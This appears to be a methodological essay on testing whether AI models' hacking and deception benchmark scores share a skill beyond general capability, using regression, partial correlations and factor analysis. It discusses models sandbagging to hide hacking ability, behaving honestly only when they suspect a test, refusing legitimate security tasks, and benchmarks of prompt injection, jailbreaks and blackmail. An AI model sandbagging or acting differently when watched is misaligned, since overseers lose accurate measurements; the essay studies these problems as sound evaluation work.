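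Refusal rates also vary between developers and with the wording of a task. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. One model refused 19.5% of the requests and another 6.6%. Models refused requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them.

The first remedy is to record refusals separately from failed attempts. Kassianik and colleagues flag a refusal when the provider's content filter is triggered, or when the model makes no tool call and uses a typical apology or policy phrase. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) goes further and gives eight models separate scores for proficiency and refusal.

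When a model refuses some runs, it is better to repeat the test with authorised access than to drop those runs, and to treat the score as missing if the model still refuses often. GPT 5.6-Sol solved all 11 of the runs it didn't refuse in the first test, so dropping the refusals would give it a perfect score, but those 11 runs may have been unusually easy. For open models, testers can also use versions that other people have modified to refuse less. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) recommends then matching the settings and including tasks unrelated to security, in case the modification has damaged the model in other ways.

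### Tools, attempts and budgets

Two models with equal skill can get different scores if one has more time, better tools or more attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, a model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance of solving it, assuming the attempts are independent. Averaging the attempts would give an expected score of 20%. In the Shanghai report, turning on extended reasoning raised Qwen-3-32b's Cybench score from 5% to 17.5%.

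Spending limits lower some models' scores much more than others'. Kassianik and colleagues rescored completed Cybench runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. Without that limit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 percentage points higher, but GPT-5.5 scored only 2.6 points higher. A low limit would therefore greatly understate Opus 4.8's hacking skill relative to GPT-5.5's.

The usual remedy is to test every model in the same setup, with the same tools, number of attempts and budget. The budget should be large enough that raising it further barely changes the scores. Even then, that setup may suit one developer's models better than another's. Testers can instead try every model in the same few setups and keep its score from the one where it does best, called its best-elicited score. They should pick each model's best setup using one half of the tasks and calculate its score on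 the other half. Otherwise, taking the highest of several noisy scores will overstate the model's skill.

### Deliberate underperformance and recognising a test

Sandbagging is a particular problem for this analysis because a model that uses its skill at scheming to hide its hacking ability may score high on deception and low on hacking. The correlation between the two scores would then be weakest among the models of most concern, those skilled at both.

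If a model's score changes depending on whether it has a reason to do well or badly, the higher score is the better estimate of skill. Testers can also check whether the model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same type. Neither method would catch a model that holds back consistently in every setup.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for propensity scores than for skill scores. A model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test will have a misleadingly low deception rate. A model that is openly instructed to deceive another player in a game has no obvious reason to play worse if it knows the game is a test, unless it is sandbagging. This is another reason to prefer tests that state the aim.

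For tests that don't state the aim, testers can compare results on obviously artificial and realistic versions of the same task. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, although finding none is weak evidence that the model had none. Ruan and colleagues found no such signs in *SchemeArena* but point out that some reasoning may never appear in the text.

### Floors and ceilings

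A test that is too hard or too easy can't distinguish between models. The Shanghai report also includes PACEBench, a set of realistic attacks on which 11 of the 21 configurations scored exactly 0. Those 11 range from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, and they surely differ in hacking skill. In deception tests, scores often reach the maximum. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tested four models in two games, and in one of them every model chose deception over confession every time, even without instructions to deceive. When every model gets the same score on a test, the correlation between that test and any other measure is undefined.

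Floors can also make two evaluations appear to share a skill when they don't. Suppose five models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and hacking scores of 0, 0, 0, 30 and 60. The best-fitting straight line predicts hacking scores of −12, 3, 18, 33 and 48, so the residuals are 12, −3, −18, −3 and 12. If deception scores stay at zero up to the same level of capability and then rise in the same way, their residuals will be identical. The partial correlation will be 1, even though capability completely explains both scores.

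The simplest remedy is to exclude any test on which many models score at or near the minimum or maximum. If the test has enough tasks, testers can instead keep only the tasks that some models solve and others fail.

### Checklist for admitting a benchmark

The percentages below are rules of thumb.

- **Stated aim:** The instructions tell the model what to achieve and that it has permission. This rules out *DECEPEVAL* and *PropensityBench* as measures of deception skill.
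- **Success that takes skill:** The score depends on how well the model deceives or hacks, beyond merely whether it tries.
- **Few refusals:** The results list refusals separately, and no model in the analysis refuses more than about 5% of runs.
- **Equal conditions:** Every model has the same tools, attempts and budget, or its best result from the same set of setups.
- **No sign of holding back:** Giving the model a reason to do well does not raise its score by more than chance would explain.
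- **Room to vary:** No more than about 10% of models score at or near the minimum or maximum.
- **No overlap:** The general capability score contains no hacking or deception tasks, and no tests of security knowledge.

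## Removing general capability by regression

A tester with two scores that measure skill can look for a shared adversarial skill by subtracting the part of each score that general capability predicts and correlating the residuals. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used the same method on language models fine-tuned on one dataset, to test whether good results on one unfamiliar test set went with good results on another. Models that do well on familiar data also tend to do well on unfamiliar data, and the raw correlations would mostly have reflected this tendency, so the paper regressed out performance on the familiar data first.

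### The procedure

1. Choose benchmarks of ordinary abilities, such as science, maths, coding and office work with tools. Leave out anything that tests hacking, security knowledge or deception.
2. Transform all the scores, including those for hacking and deception, so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more.
3. Standardise the ordinary benchmarks and average them, which gives each model one general capability score.
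4. Fit a line that predicts hacking from the general score, and another that predicts deception from it. Subtract each model's predicted scores from its actual ones.
5. Correlate the two sets of residuals across models.

The transformation is needed because percentages bunch up at the ends of the scale. The usual choice is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of tasks solved. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no logit. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's general index, handles a similar problem by treating these scores as 0.1% and 99.9%.

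Some benchmarks have a true maximum below 100%, which the analyst should correct for first. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them permit the kind of attack the benchmark requires. Epoch AI therefore counts 65% as a full score, which turns a raw score of 50% into 77%.

The table below applies the last three steps to the five invented models from the first section. It uses the raw percentages to keep the arithmetic simple.

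| Model | Hacking, actual | Hacking, predicted | Residual | Deception, actual | Deception, predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | −7 | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| B | 20 | 21 | −1 | 40 | 41 | −1 |
| C | 40 | 26 | +14 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| D | 30 | 39 | −9 | 70 | 59 | +11 |
| E | 50 | 48 | +2 | 60 | 69 | −9 |

Models A and C each have residuals with the same sign on both tests, while D and E each have a positive residual on one test and a negative residual on the other. The two pairs' contributions to the partial correlation cancel almost exactly, so it was only −0.02.

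### The partial-correlation formula

An analyst who has only the correlations can get the same answer without calculating any residuals. Let r be the correlation between hacking and deception, h the correlation between hacking and the general score, and d the correlation between deception and the general score. Then

partial correlation = (r − hd) / √((1 − h²)(1 − d²))

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation predicted by the product rule. The denominator adjusts for how much of the variation in each score general capability does not explain.

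With the correlations used earlier (h = 0.85, d = 0.75 and r = 0.70), the numerator is 0.70 − (0.85 × 0.75) = 0.0625. General capability leaves 28% of the variance in hacking and 44% of the variance in deception unexplained, so the denominator is √(0.28 × 0.44) = 0.35. The partial correlation is therefore 0.0625 / 0.35 = 0.18.

With 30 models, the partial correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.51, so it is only weak evidence of a small shared skill. A tester would need about 240 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of this size.

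### Measurement error in the general score

The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the general score is only an estimate. If a model's general score happens to be lower than its true capability, the regression will predict hacking and deception scores that are too low, and the model will look surprisingly good at both. The reverse happens when the general score is too high. Across many models, these errors make the residuals correlate even if the two tests share nothing except general capability.

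Measurement error in the general score can by itself produce a partial correlation as large as the one in the example. If the general score has a reliability of 0.90 and correlates with the two evaluations at 0.85 and 0.75, the partial correlation between them will be about 0.20 even with no shared adversarial skill, slightly more than the 0.18 in the example.

To correct for the error, we divide h and d by 0.95, the square root of the reliability. This raises h from 0.85 to 0.90 and d from 0.75 to 0.79. Putting the unrounded values into the formula gives −0.03, so the apparent shared skill disappears.

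The correction is very sensitive to the reliability:

| Reliability of the general score | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 0.85 | −0.22 |
| 0.80 | −0.57 |

The sign of the partial correlation changes at a reliability of about 0.91. An analyst who knows only that the reliability is between 0.85 and 0.95 can't tell whether the models that are unusually good at hacking are unusually good or unusually bad at deceiving. Noise in the hacking and deception scores is less serious, because it usually pulls the partial correlation towards zero but doesn't change its sign.

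Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that even the sign of the partial correlation between true scores cannot safely be inferred from observed scores, and that the corrected value sometimes has an overwhelming sampling error. Wetcher-Hendricks (2021), in *Correcting the Correction*, revised a 1969 formula that combined the correction for attenuation and the partial correlation in one step. Correcting each correlation first and then using the ordinary partial correlation formula, as above, is easier to check.

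*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and across 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

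Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives become more common as the sample grows, because a large sample makes it easier to detect the part of the confounder that the noisy control missed. In the hacking example, with a reliability of 0.90 and no shared skill, a standard significance test would give a false positive about 18% of the time with 30 models and about 82% of the time with 200, compared with the nominal rate of 5%. They recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error, but show that these often need surprisingly large samples.

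An analyst can estimate the reliability by splitting the general benchmarks into two halves and correlating the models' average scores on them. If the halves correlate at 0.82, the full set has an estimated reliability of 2 × 0.82 / (1 + 0.82) = 0.90. The split should be by benchmark, not by question. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two knowledge tests had reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97 when split by question, but those figures show only that each test measures its own content consistently, not that it measures general capability well.

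Reliability also depends on which models are in the study. Suppose the errors in a general score have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 1 − 9/100 = 0.91. If the analyst keeps only recent frontier models and the standard deviation of the scores falls to 6, the reliability falls to 1 − 9/36 = 0.75. Restricting the study to similar models avoids pooling generations but makes the correction for measurement error more important.

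### Contaminated scores, narrow scores and curved relations

A general score that includes the target benchmarks can create a spurious negative partial correlation between them. In the extreme case, where the general score is the average of hacking and deception, any model above this average on hacking must be below it on deception by the same amount, so the residuals correlate at −1. The effect can still be large when the score includes other benchmarks too. In the invented table, using the average of all four benchmarks instead of just science and coding changes the partial correlation from −0.02 to about −0.6. A tester might conclude that hacking and deception trade off against each other, when the change is due only to the choice of control.

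A general score can also be too narrow. Hacking agents run commands, read the output and follow a plan over many steps, and a deception test may also require long interactions. Multiple-choice questions test little of this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a rank correlation of only 0.60 between a composite of two knowledge tests and success on τ²-bench, in which a model uses tools to handle customer-service tasks. Controlling for such a composite leaves a lot of agentic skill in the residuals.

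For example, suppose hacking and deception scores each correlate at 0.6 with knowledge and at 0.6 with agentic skill, and knowledge and agentic skill are uncorrelated. The hacking and deception scores will then correlate at 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Controlling for knowledge alone leaves a partial correlation of 0.56, even though no adversarial skill is involved. The analyst should therefore also control for agentic benchmarks that have no opponent, such as ordinary software tasks, and check whether the partial correlation falls.

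Fitting a straight line to a curved relation can make the partial correlation too high or too low. In the previous section's example, two tests that were too hard for weak models had a spurious partial correlation of 1. A hard test and an easy one can produce a spurious negative correlation. Suppose five models with capabilities of 1 to 5 score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% on a hard hacking test, and 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on an easy deception test. Capability completely determines both scores, but the hacking curve gets steeper while the deception curve flattens out. The residuals from straight-line fits therefore correlate at −0.98.

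I chose these scores to have logits that rise in a straight line, apart from rounding, so the transformation removes the problem. The logits of real scores are rarely this linear, so it helps to plot the residuals against the general score and, if they form a curve, add the square of the general score to the regression. Using ranks also helps, since a rank depends only on the order of the models.

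### Whether regression removes the skill itself

Another objection is that adversarial reasoning may be part of general capability. A model that is good at working out what other people believe may also be better at explaining a proof or spotting the flaw in a program. If so, the general score partly reflects adversarial reasoning, and controlling for that score removes some of the skill the analyst is trying to measure, a problem statisticians call over-control.

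Broad training could have the same effect even if the abilities are quite different. If hacking and deception both improve as by-products of general training, as Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview's hacking, both will rise with general capability. If adversarial reasoning correlated at 0.9 with general capability across models, only 19% of its variance would remain after the regression, and measurement error could easily hide that remainder.

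The hypothesis concerns a skill beyond general capability. If adversarial reasoning always rises in step with other abilities, a separate factor for it would add nothing to a forecast based on a general capability score. A tester who wants to know whether hacking scores carry extra information about deception is therefore right to remove the effect of general capability.

This reply seems convincing for prediction but less so for explanation. Two abilities that have always improved together might stop doing so if a developer trained only one of them, as in the first section's example of extra security training. A regression across models with mostly broad training could miss that possibility. A partial correlation near zero would therefore mean that existing models provide no evidence of a distinct skill, but hacking and deception could still rely on the same kind of reasoning.

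Analysts can easily avoid one form of over-control by leaving benchmarks based on poker, negotiation or other strategic games out of the general capability score, because these benchmarks may measure adversarial reasoning directly. If an analyst is unsure about a benchmark, the simplest check is to run the regression with and without it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Cyber ECI

Building a good general score takes a lot of data, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a ready-made alternative. It combines many benchmarks even though most models have taken only some of them. Its formula comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

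expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

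Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. It includes a model if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that real benchmarks fit this assumption only approximately, so a five-point gap may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The order of the models is more reliable, and the essay reports that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks, so an analyst could run the regression on ranks as a check.

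The Cyber ECI applies the same formula to hacking. Epoch AI first fits the general benchmarks and 34 cybersecurity benchmarks together, which puts all their difficulties on one scale. It then holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cybersecurity scores alone. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a value. The published general ECI, which Epoch AI shows next to the Cyber ECI, comes from a separate fit without the extra benchmarks.

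The difference between a model's Cyber ECI and its general ECI works as a residual. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on hacking tests like a typical model with a general ECI of 160, so it is five points better at hacking than expected from its general capability.

Regression is safer than subtraction, however, because subtraction assumes that the Cyber ECI rises by one point for each point of general ECI. Suppose the true line passes through 150 on both scales but rises by only 0.8 points per point of general ECI. A typical model with a general ECI of 130 would then have a Cyber ECI of 134, and subtraction would make it appear four points better at hacking than expected. To test the adversarial-reasoning hypothesis, an analyst would also need comparable residuals for deception, which the Cyber ECI cannot provide.

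The two indices also can't be used to tell whether hacking has improved faster than other abilities. Suppose that on some absolute scale, general capability rises by 10 units a year and hacking by 20. Because Epoch AI gives the two indices the same overall pace, both would rise by about 10 points a year. The gap between a typical model's two scores would stay near zero, even though hacking was improving twice as fast. The gap is still useful for comparing models with one another, since it would reveal a sudden jump by one model or a change in one developer's models relative to the rest.

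### Leads and lags measured in months

Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months comes from comparing its Cyber ECI with a trend over time, not with its general ECI. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for that lead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

A model can be ahead of the trend over time without being unusually good at hacking for its general capability. For example, a model might score 160 on the Cyber ECI when the trend for its release date is 150. If its general ECI is also 160, the gap between the two scores is zero, and the model is ahead of the trend only because it is more capable in general. The seven-month lead therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has a hacking-specific advantage, let alone an adversarial one.

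Comparing lags on the two indices comes closer to isolating a difference in hacking. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models on both. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that they had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, on the general index since January. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

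The difference of two to three months might mean open-weight models are weaker at hacking than their general capability suggests. But the dates of the two figures are almost five months apart, and the May figure is an average over several months while the October one is for a single leading model. The general lag also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. Comparing the same models on the same date would be much more informative.

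Estimates of the lag in hacking also differ. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lower end of that range equals the general lag. Even a clear deficit in hacking could have ordinary causes, such as less training on security tasks, and would not imply anything about deception.

### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

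*Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) is a useful test of how well partial correlations work on real models. It measures safety behaviour, such as whether a model carries out harmful requests, but does not measure how well models hack or deceive, so its results are not evidence for or against an adversarial-reasoning factor.

The audit covered up to 22 models released in 2024–25 by nine developers, and four benchmarks:

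- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Twenty-one models gave usable results.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return. All 22 models took it.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Nineteen models had scores.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models took it, too few to analyse.

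The audit measured general capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. It converted all the scores to ranks, regressed them on the capability ranks and correlated the residuals. It compared each safety benchmark with three outside measures: success on τ²-bench, avoiding blackmail or leaks in 100 fictional decisions, and refusing harmful requests under three jailbreak templates.

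The table gives the partial correlations, with 95% intervals in brackets. A higher score always means that the model was safer or more successful. The R-Judge score is the share of harmless records that a model identifies as harmless.

| Benchmark | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
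| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

The intervals come from resampling whole developers, because models from one company are not independent. Only one of the nine intervals excludes zero, the one for AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so we would expect a strong partial correlation between them. However, two models had no AgentHarm score, and if both were very safe, this interval would include zero.

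The other eight results are inconclusive. With 18 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was at least 0.62. It would almost certainly have missed a partial correlation of 0.18, as in the hacking example.

The sign of the correlation also depended on how R-Judge was scored. On a panel of 18 models, the partial correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.41 when the R-Judge score was the share of harmless records identified correctly, and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records identified correctly. Neither figure was statistically significant. R-Judge's official score also has a weakness, because a model that called every record unsafe would get 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

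The audit later added newer models, bringing the total to 41 from 12 developers, and looked at how general capability related to safety within each developer's range. These are ordinary rank correlations:

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
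| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

Within Anthropic and OpenAI, more capable models were safer on both measures, while within Meta, Google and Mistral they were less safe on both. With only four to eight models per developer, much of this could be chance. But developers also differed after the audit adjusted for capability. Among the seven developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks. In an analysis of hacking and deception that ignores developers, such differences could be mistaken for a shared skill.

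The audit's clearest warning is that correlations from small samples are unreliable. With the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which would suggest that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the audit drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model result was unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39.

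## Principal-component and factor analysis of a benchmark suite

Regression compares two scores at a time, and the analyst must decide beforehand which benchmarks measure general capability. Principal-component analysis and factor analysis instead estimate the general dimension from the correlations among all the benchmarks in a suite. If hacking and deception share a skill beyond general capability, it should appear as a smaller dimension that both kinds of test load on.

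### Principal-component analysis step by step

The first section used this method to find one component, the weighted sum of the standardised benchmarks that varies most across models. The full procedure finds as many components as there are benchmarks:

1. Find the first component in this way.
2. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component.
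3. Repeat until there are as many components as benchmarks, keeping each new one uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

A component's variance is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 varies as much as a single benchmark. The invented table of five models gives these four components:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Science | Coding | Hacking | Deception |
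|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 81% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 9% | 0.37 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.49 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 3% | −0.60 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The weights on the first component are all positive, so the later components must mix positive and negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. A component for adversarial skill would therefore give hacking and deception one sign, and science and coding the other. Only the fourth and smallest component has this pattern, which is consistent with the partial correlation of −0.02 in the same table.

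### How factor analysis differs

Principal-component analysis repackages all the variance in the scores, including measurement error and whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis assumes that each score has a part that comes from shared factors and a part that is unique to the benchmark, and it tries to explain only the shared part. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the method to the behaviour of AI agents, writes the model as

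R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations between benchmarks, Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ holds each benchmark's unique variance. Unique variance does not affect the correlation between two benchmarks. With a single factor, that correlation is the product of the two loadings, which is the product rule from the second section.

The two methods give different percentages of explained variance for the same data. The six correlations in the invented table average 0.75. If they were all exactly 0.75, factor analysis would give every benchmark a loading of 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), and the factor would explain 75% of the variance. Principal-component analysis would give 81%, because its first component also includes some of each benchmark's unique variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis to separate shared skill from task-specific noise.

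### Parallel analysis

Even random numbers produce components. In a small table some columns will correlate by chance, and the method is designed to find whichever combination varies most. Parallel analysis estimates how large these chance components are:

1. Generate a table of random numbers with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real one, or shuffle each real column separately.
2. Calculate its eigenvalues.
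3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and note the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue, the second, and so on.
4. Keep the real components, in order, for as long as each exceeds the 95th percentile for its position.

An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which keeps too many in small samples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* includes an analysis of six benchmarks and nine models in which the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The older rule would have kept that component, but the 95th percentile for the second eigenvalue across 10,000 shuffles was 1.92.

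When the general factor is very strong, parallel analysis has the opposite weakness and can miss a real second component. In the same paper's main analysis, of five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a total of 5. The second needed to exceed 1.48, so it could not have passed even if it had accounted for all of the remaining 0.50. The same is true of six of the paper's seven parallel analyses, so finding no second component in those six is almost no evidence that one doesn't exist.

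### A weak adversarial factor among 12 benchmarks

Suppose a suite has six ordinary benchmarks, three hacking benchmarks and three deception benchmarks. All 12 load at 0.85 on general capability, and the six adversarial ones also load at 0.3 on a shared adversarial factor. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. General capability therefore accounts for 12 × 0.7225 = 8.67 of the 12 units of variance, or 72%. The adversarial factor accounts for 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 units, or 4.5%.

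With 30 models, random data would give a first component of roughly 2.2 units and a second of roughly 1.8. The 95th percentile for the second component would be about 2 units, nearly four times the size of the adversarial factor.

Testing more models would not solve the problem. The first component captures part of the adversarial factor, and even with unlimited data the second eigenvalue would be only 0.50. The noise threshold never falls below 1, because the eigenvalues of random data average 1. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* used a version of parallel analysis that avoids this limit by first removing each benchmark's estimated unique variance. Its noise thresholds shrink towards zero as more models are tested, so a small factor can eventually exceed them.

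A fairer comparison for 30 models is with simulated data in which the benchmarks share only a general factor. General capability leaves only 28% of each benchmark's variance unexplained, so the components that arise by chance are smaller too, and the largest would average about 0.6 units. A real adversarial factor would produce a second component averaging about 0.7 units, which is well within the range that chance produces.

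### Rotation

An analyst who keeps two or more factors also has to decide how to orient them, because many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. Switching from one set to another is called rotation. Varimax, a widely used method, chooses the orientation in which the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, so that each benchmark tends to load heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest.

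Rotation can make a weak factor look strong. Applied to the suite of 12 benchmarks, varimax gives these loadings:

| Benchmarks | General factor | Adversarial factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary | 0.85 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Six adversarial | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Both pairs of columns imply the same correlations. For an ordinary benchmark and an adversarial one, the original loadings give 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, and the rotated loadings give 0.69 × 0.52 + 0.49 × 0.74 = 0.72. But rotated factor 2 accounts for 4.7 units of variance, or 39%. An analyst could easily call it adversarial reasoning and conclude that it matters a great deal, even though most of it is general capability.

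The names of published factors can also be misleading. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applied varimax to models' answers to questions from six benchmarks and named the three resulting factors after the questions that loaded most strongly. It named one "misconception resistance" because TruthfulQA questions dominate it. TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.81 with general capability in *Safetywashing*, so that factor may also contain a good deal of general capability.

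### The bifactor model

The bifactor model avoids this problem by giving general capability a factor of its own. Every test loads on the general factor and on one narrower group factor, such as hacking or deception:

score = (general loading × general factor) + (group loading × group factor) + unique part

In a standard bifactor model, the group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another. To test for adversarial reasoning, an analyst would let the hacking and deception factors correlate. A positive correlation would mean that, among models of equal general capability, those better at hacking also tend to be better at deception, as the hypothesis predicts.

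Estimating the loadings requires several benchmarks of each kind. With one hacking test and one deception test, there is only one leftover covariance. If it is 0.09, the loadings could be 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.9 and 0.1. Three tests that share a factor give three covariances, enough to calculate their three loadings.

Including several tests of each kind also helps separate adversarial skill from narrower skills. The table shows the covariances that would remain in the example after removing general capability, both with one shared factor and with two separate ones.

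| Pair of benchmarks | Number of pairs | One adversarial factor | Separate hacking and deception factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hacking | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two deception | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One hacking, one deception | 9 | 0.09 | 0 |

Only the nine mixed pairs distinguish the two cases. A suite with six hacking tests and no deception tests could produce a clear leftover factor, but it would be a cyber factor. It could come from security knowledge, skill with command-line tools, or differences in how often models refuse to hack, none of which would help a model deceive an overseer.

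Knowing in advance which pairs to examine also makes the test far more sensitive. In the example, one hacking test and one deception test have a partial correlation of 0.32. Averaging the three tests of each kind cancels much of their unique variance and raises the partial correlation to 0.59. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.79, so the analyst could detect a factor that parallel analysis would miss. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows each model's general capability exactly and that the hacking tests share only general and adversarial skill, and neither assumption would hold fully in real data.

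Letting group factors correlate has a drawback, which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured in *AI Cartography* on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They compared six possible structures for the answers to six benchmarks, using repeated random samples of questions. Three of them matter here. In the table, lower misfit is better. The prediction score is for answers held back from the fitting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

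| Structure | Misfit | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Bifactor, uncorrelated group factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor, correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure fitted best but predicted worst, which is a typical sign of overfitting. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, the flexible ones still fitted well, even though the groups were meaningless. A good fit for a model with correlated hacking and deception factors would therefore be weak evidence for those factors. The analyst should check that this model predicts new scores better than the simpler one, and that its advantage disappears when the labels are shuffled.

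### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's analysis of its own benchmark data gives an example of a leftover component. Epoch AI started with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It used each model's best result across reasoning settings. After a logit transformation, it filled each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, then ran a principal-component analysis.

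The first component captured about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The 12 largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and together made up 80% of the total weight. In parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest were no larger than noise.

These were the largest weights on the second component:

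| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Greg Burnham, who wrote the essay, first described the component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps at maths. A colleague looked at the models and said it was simply Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Burnham called the component "Claudiness" and attributed it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

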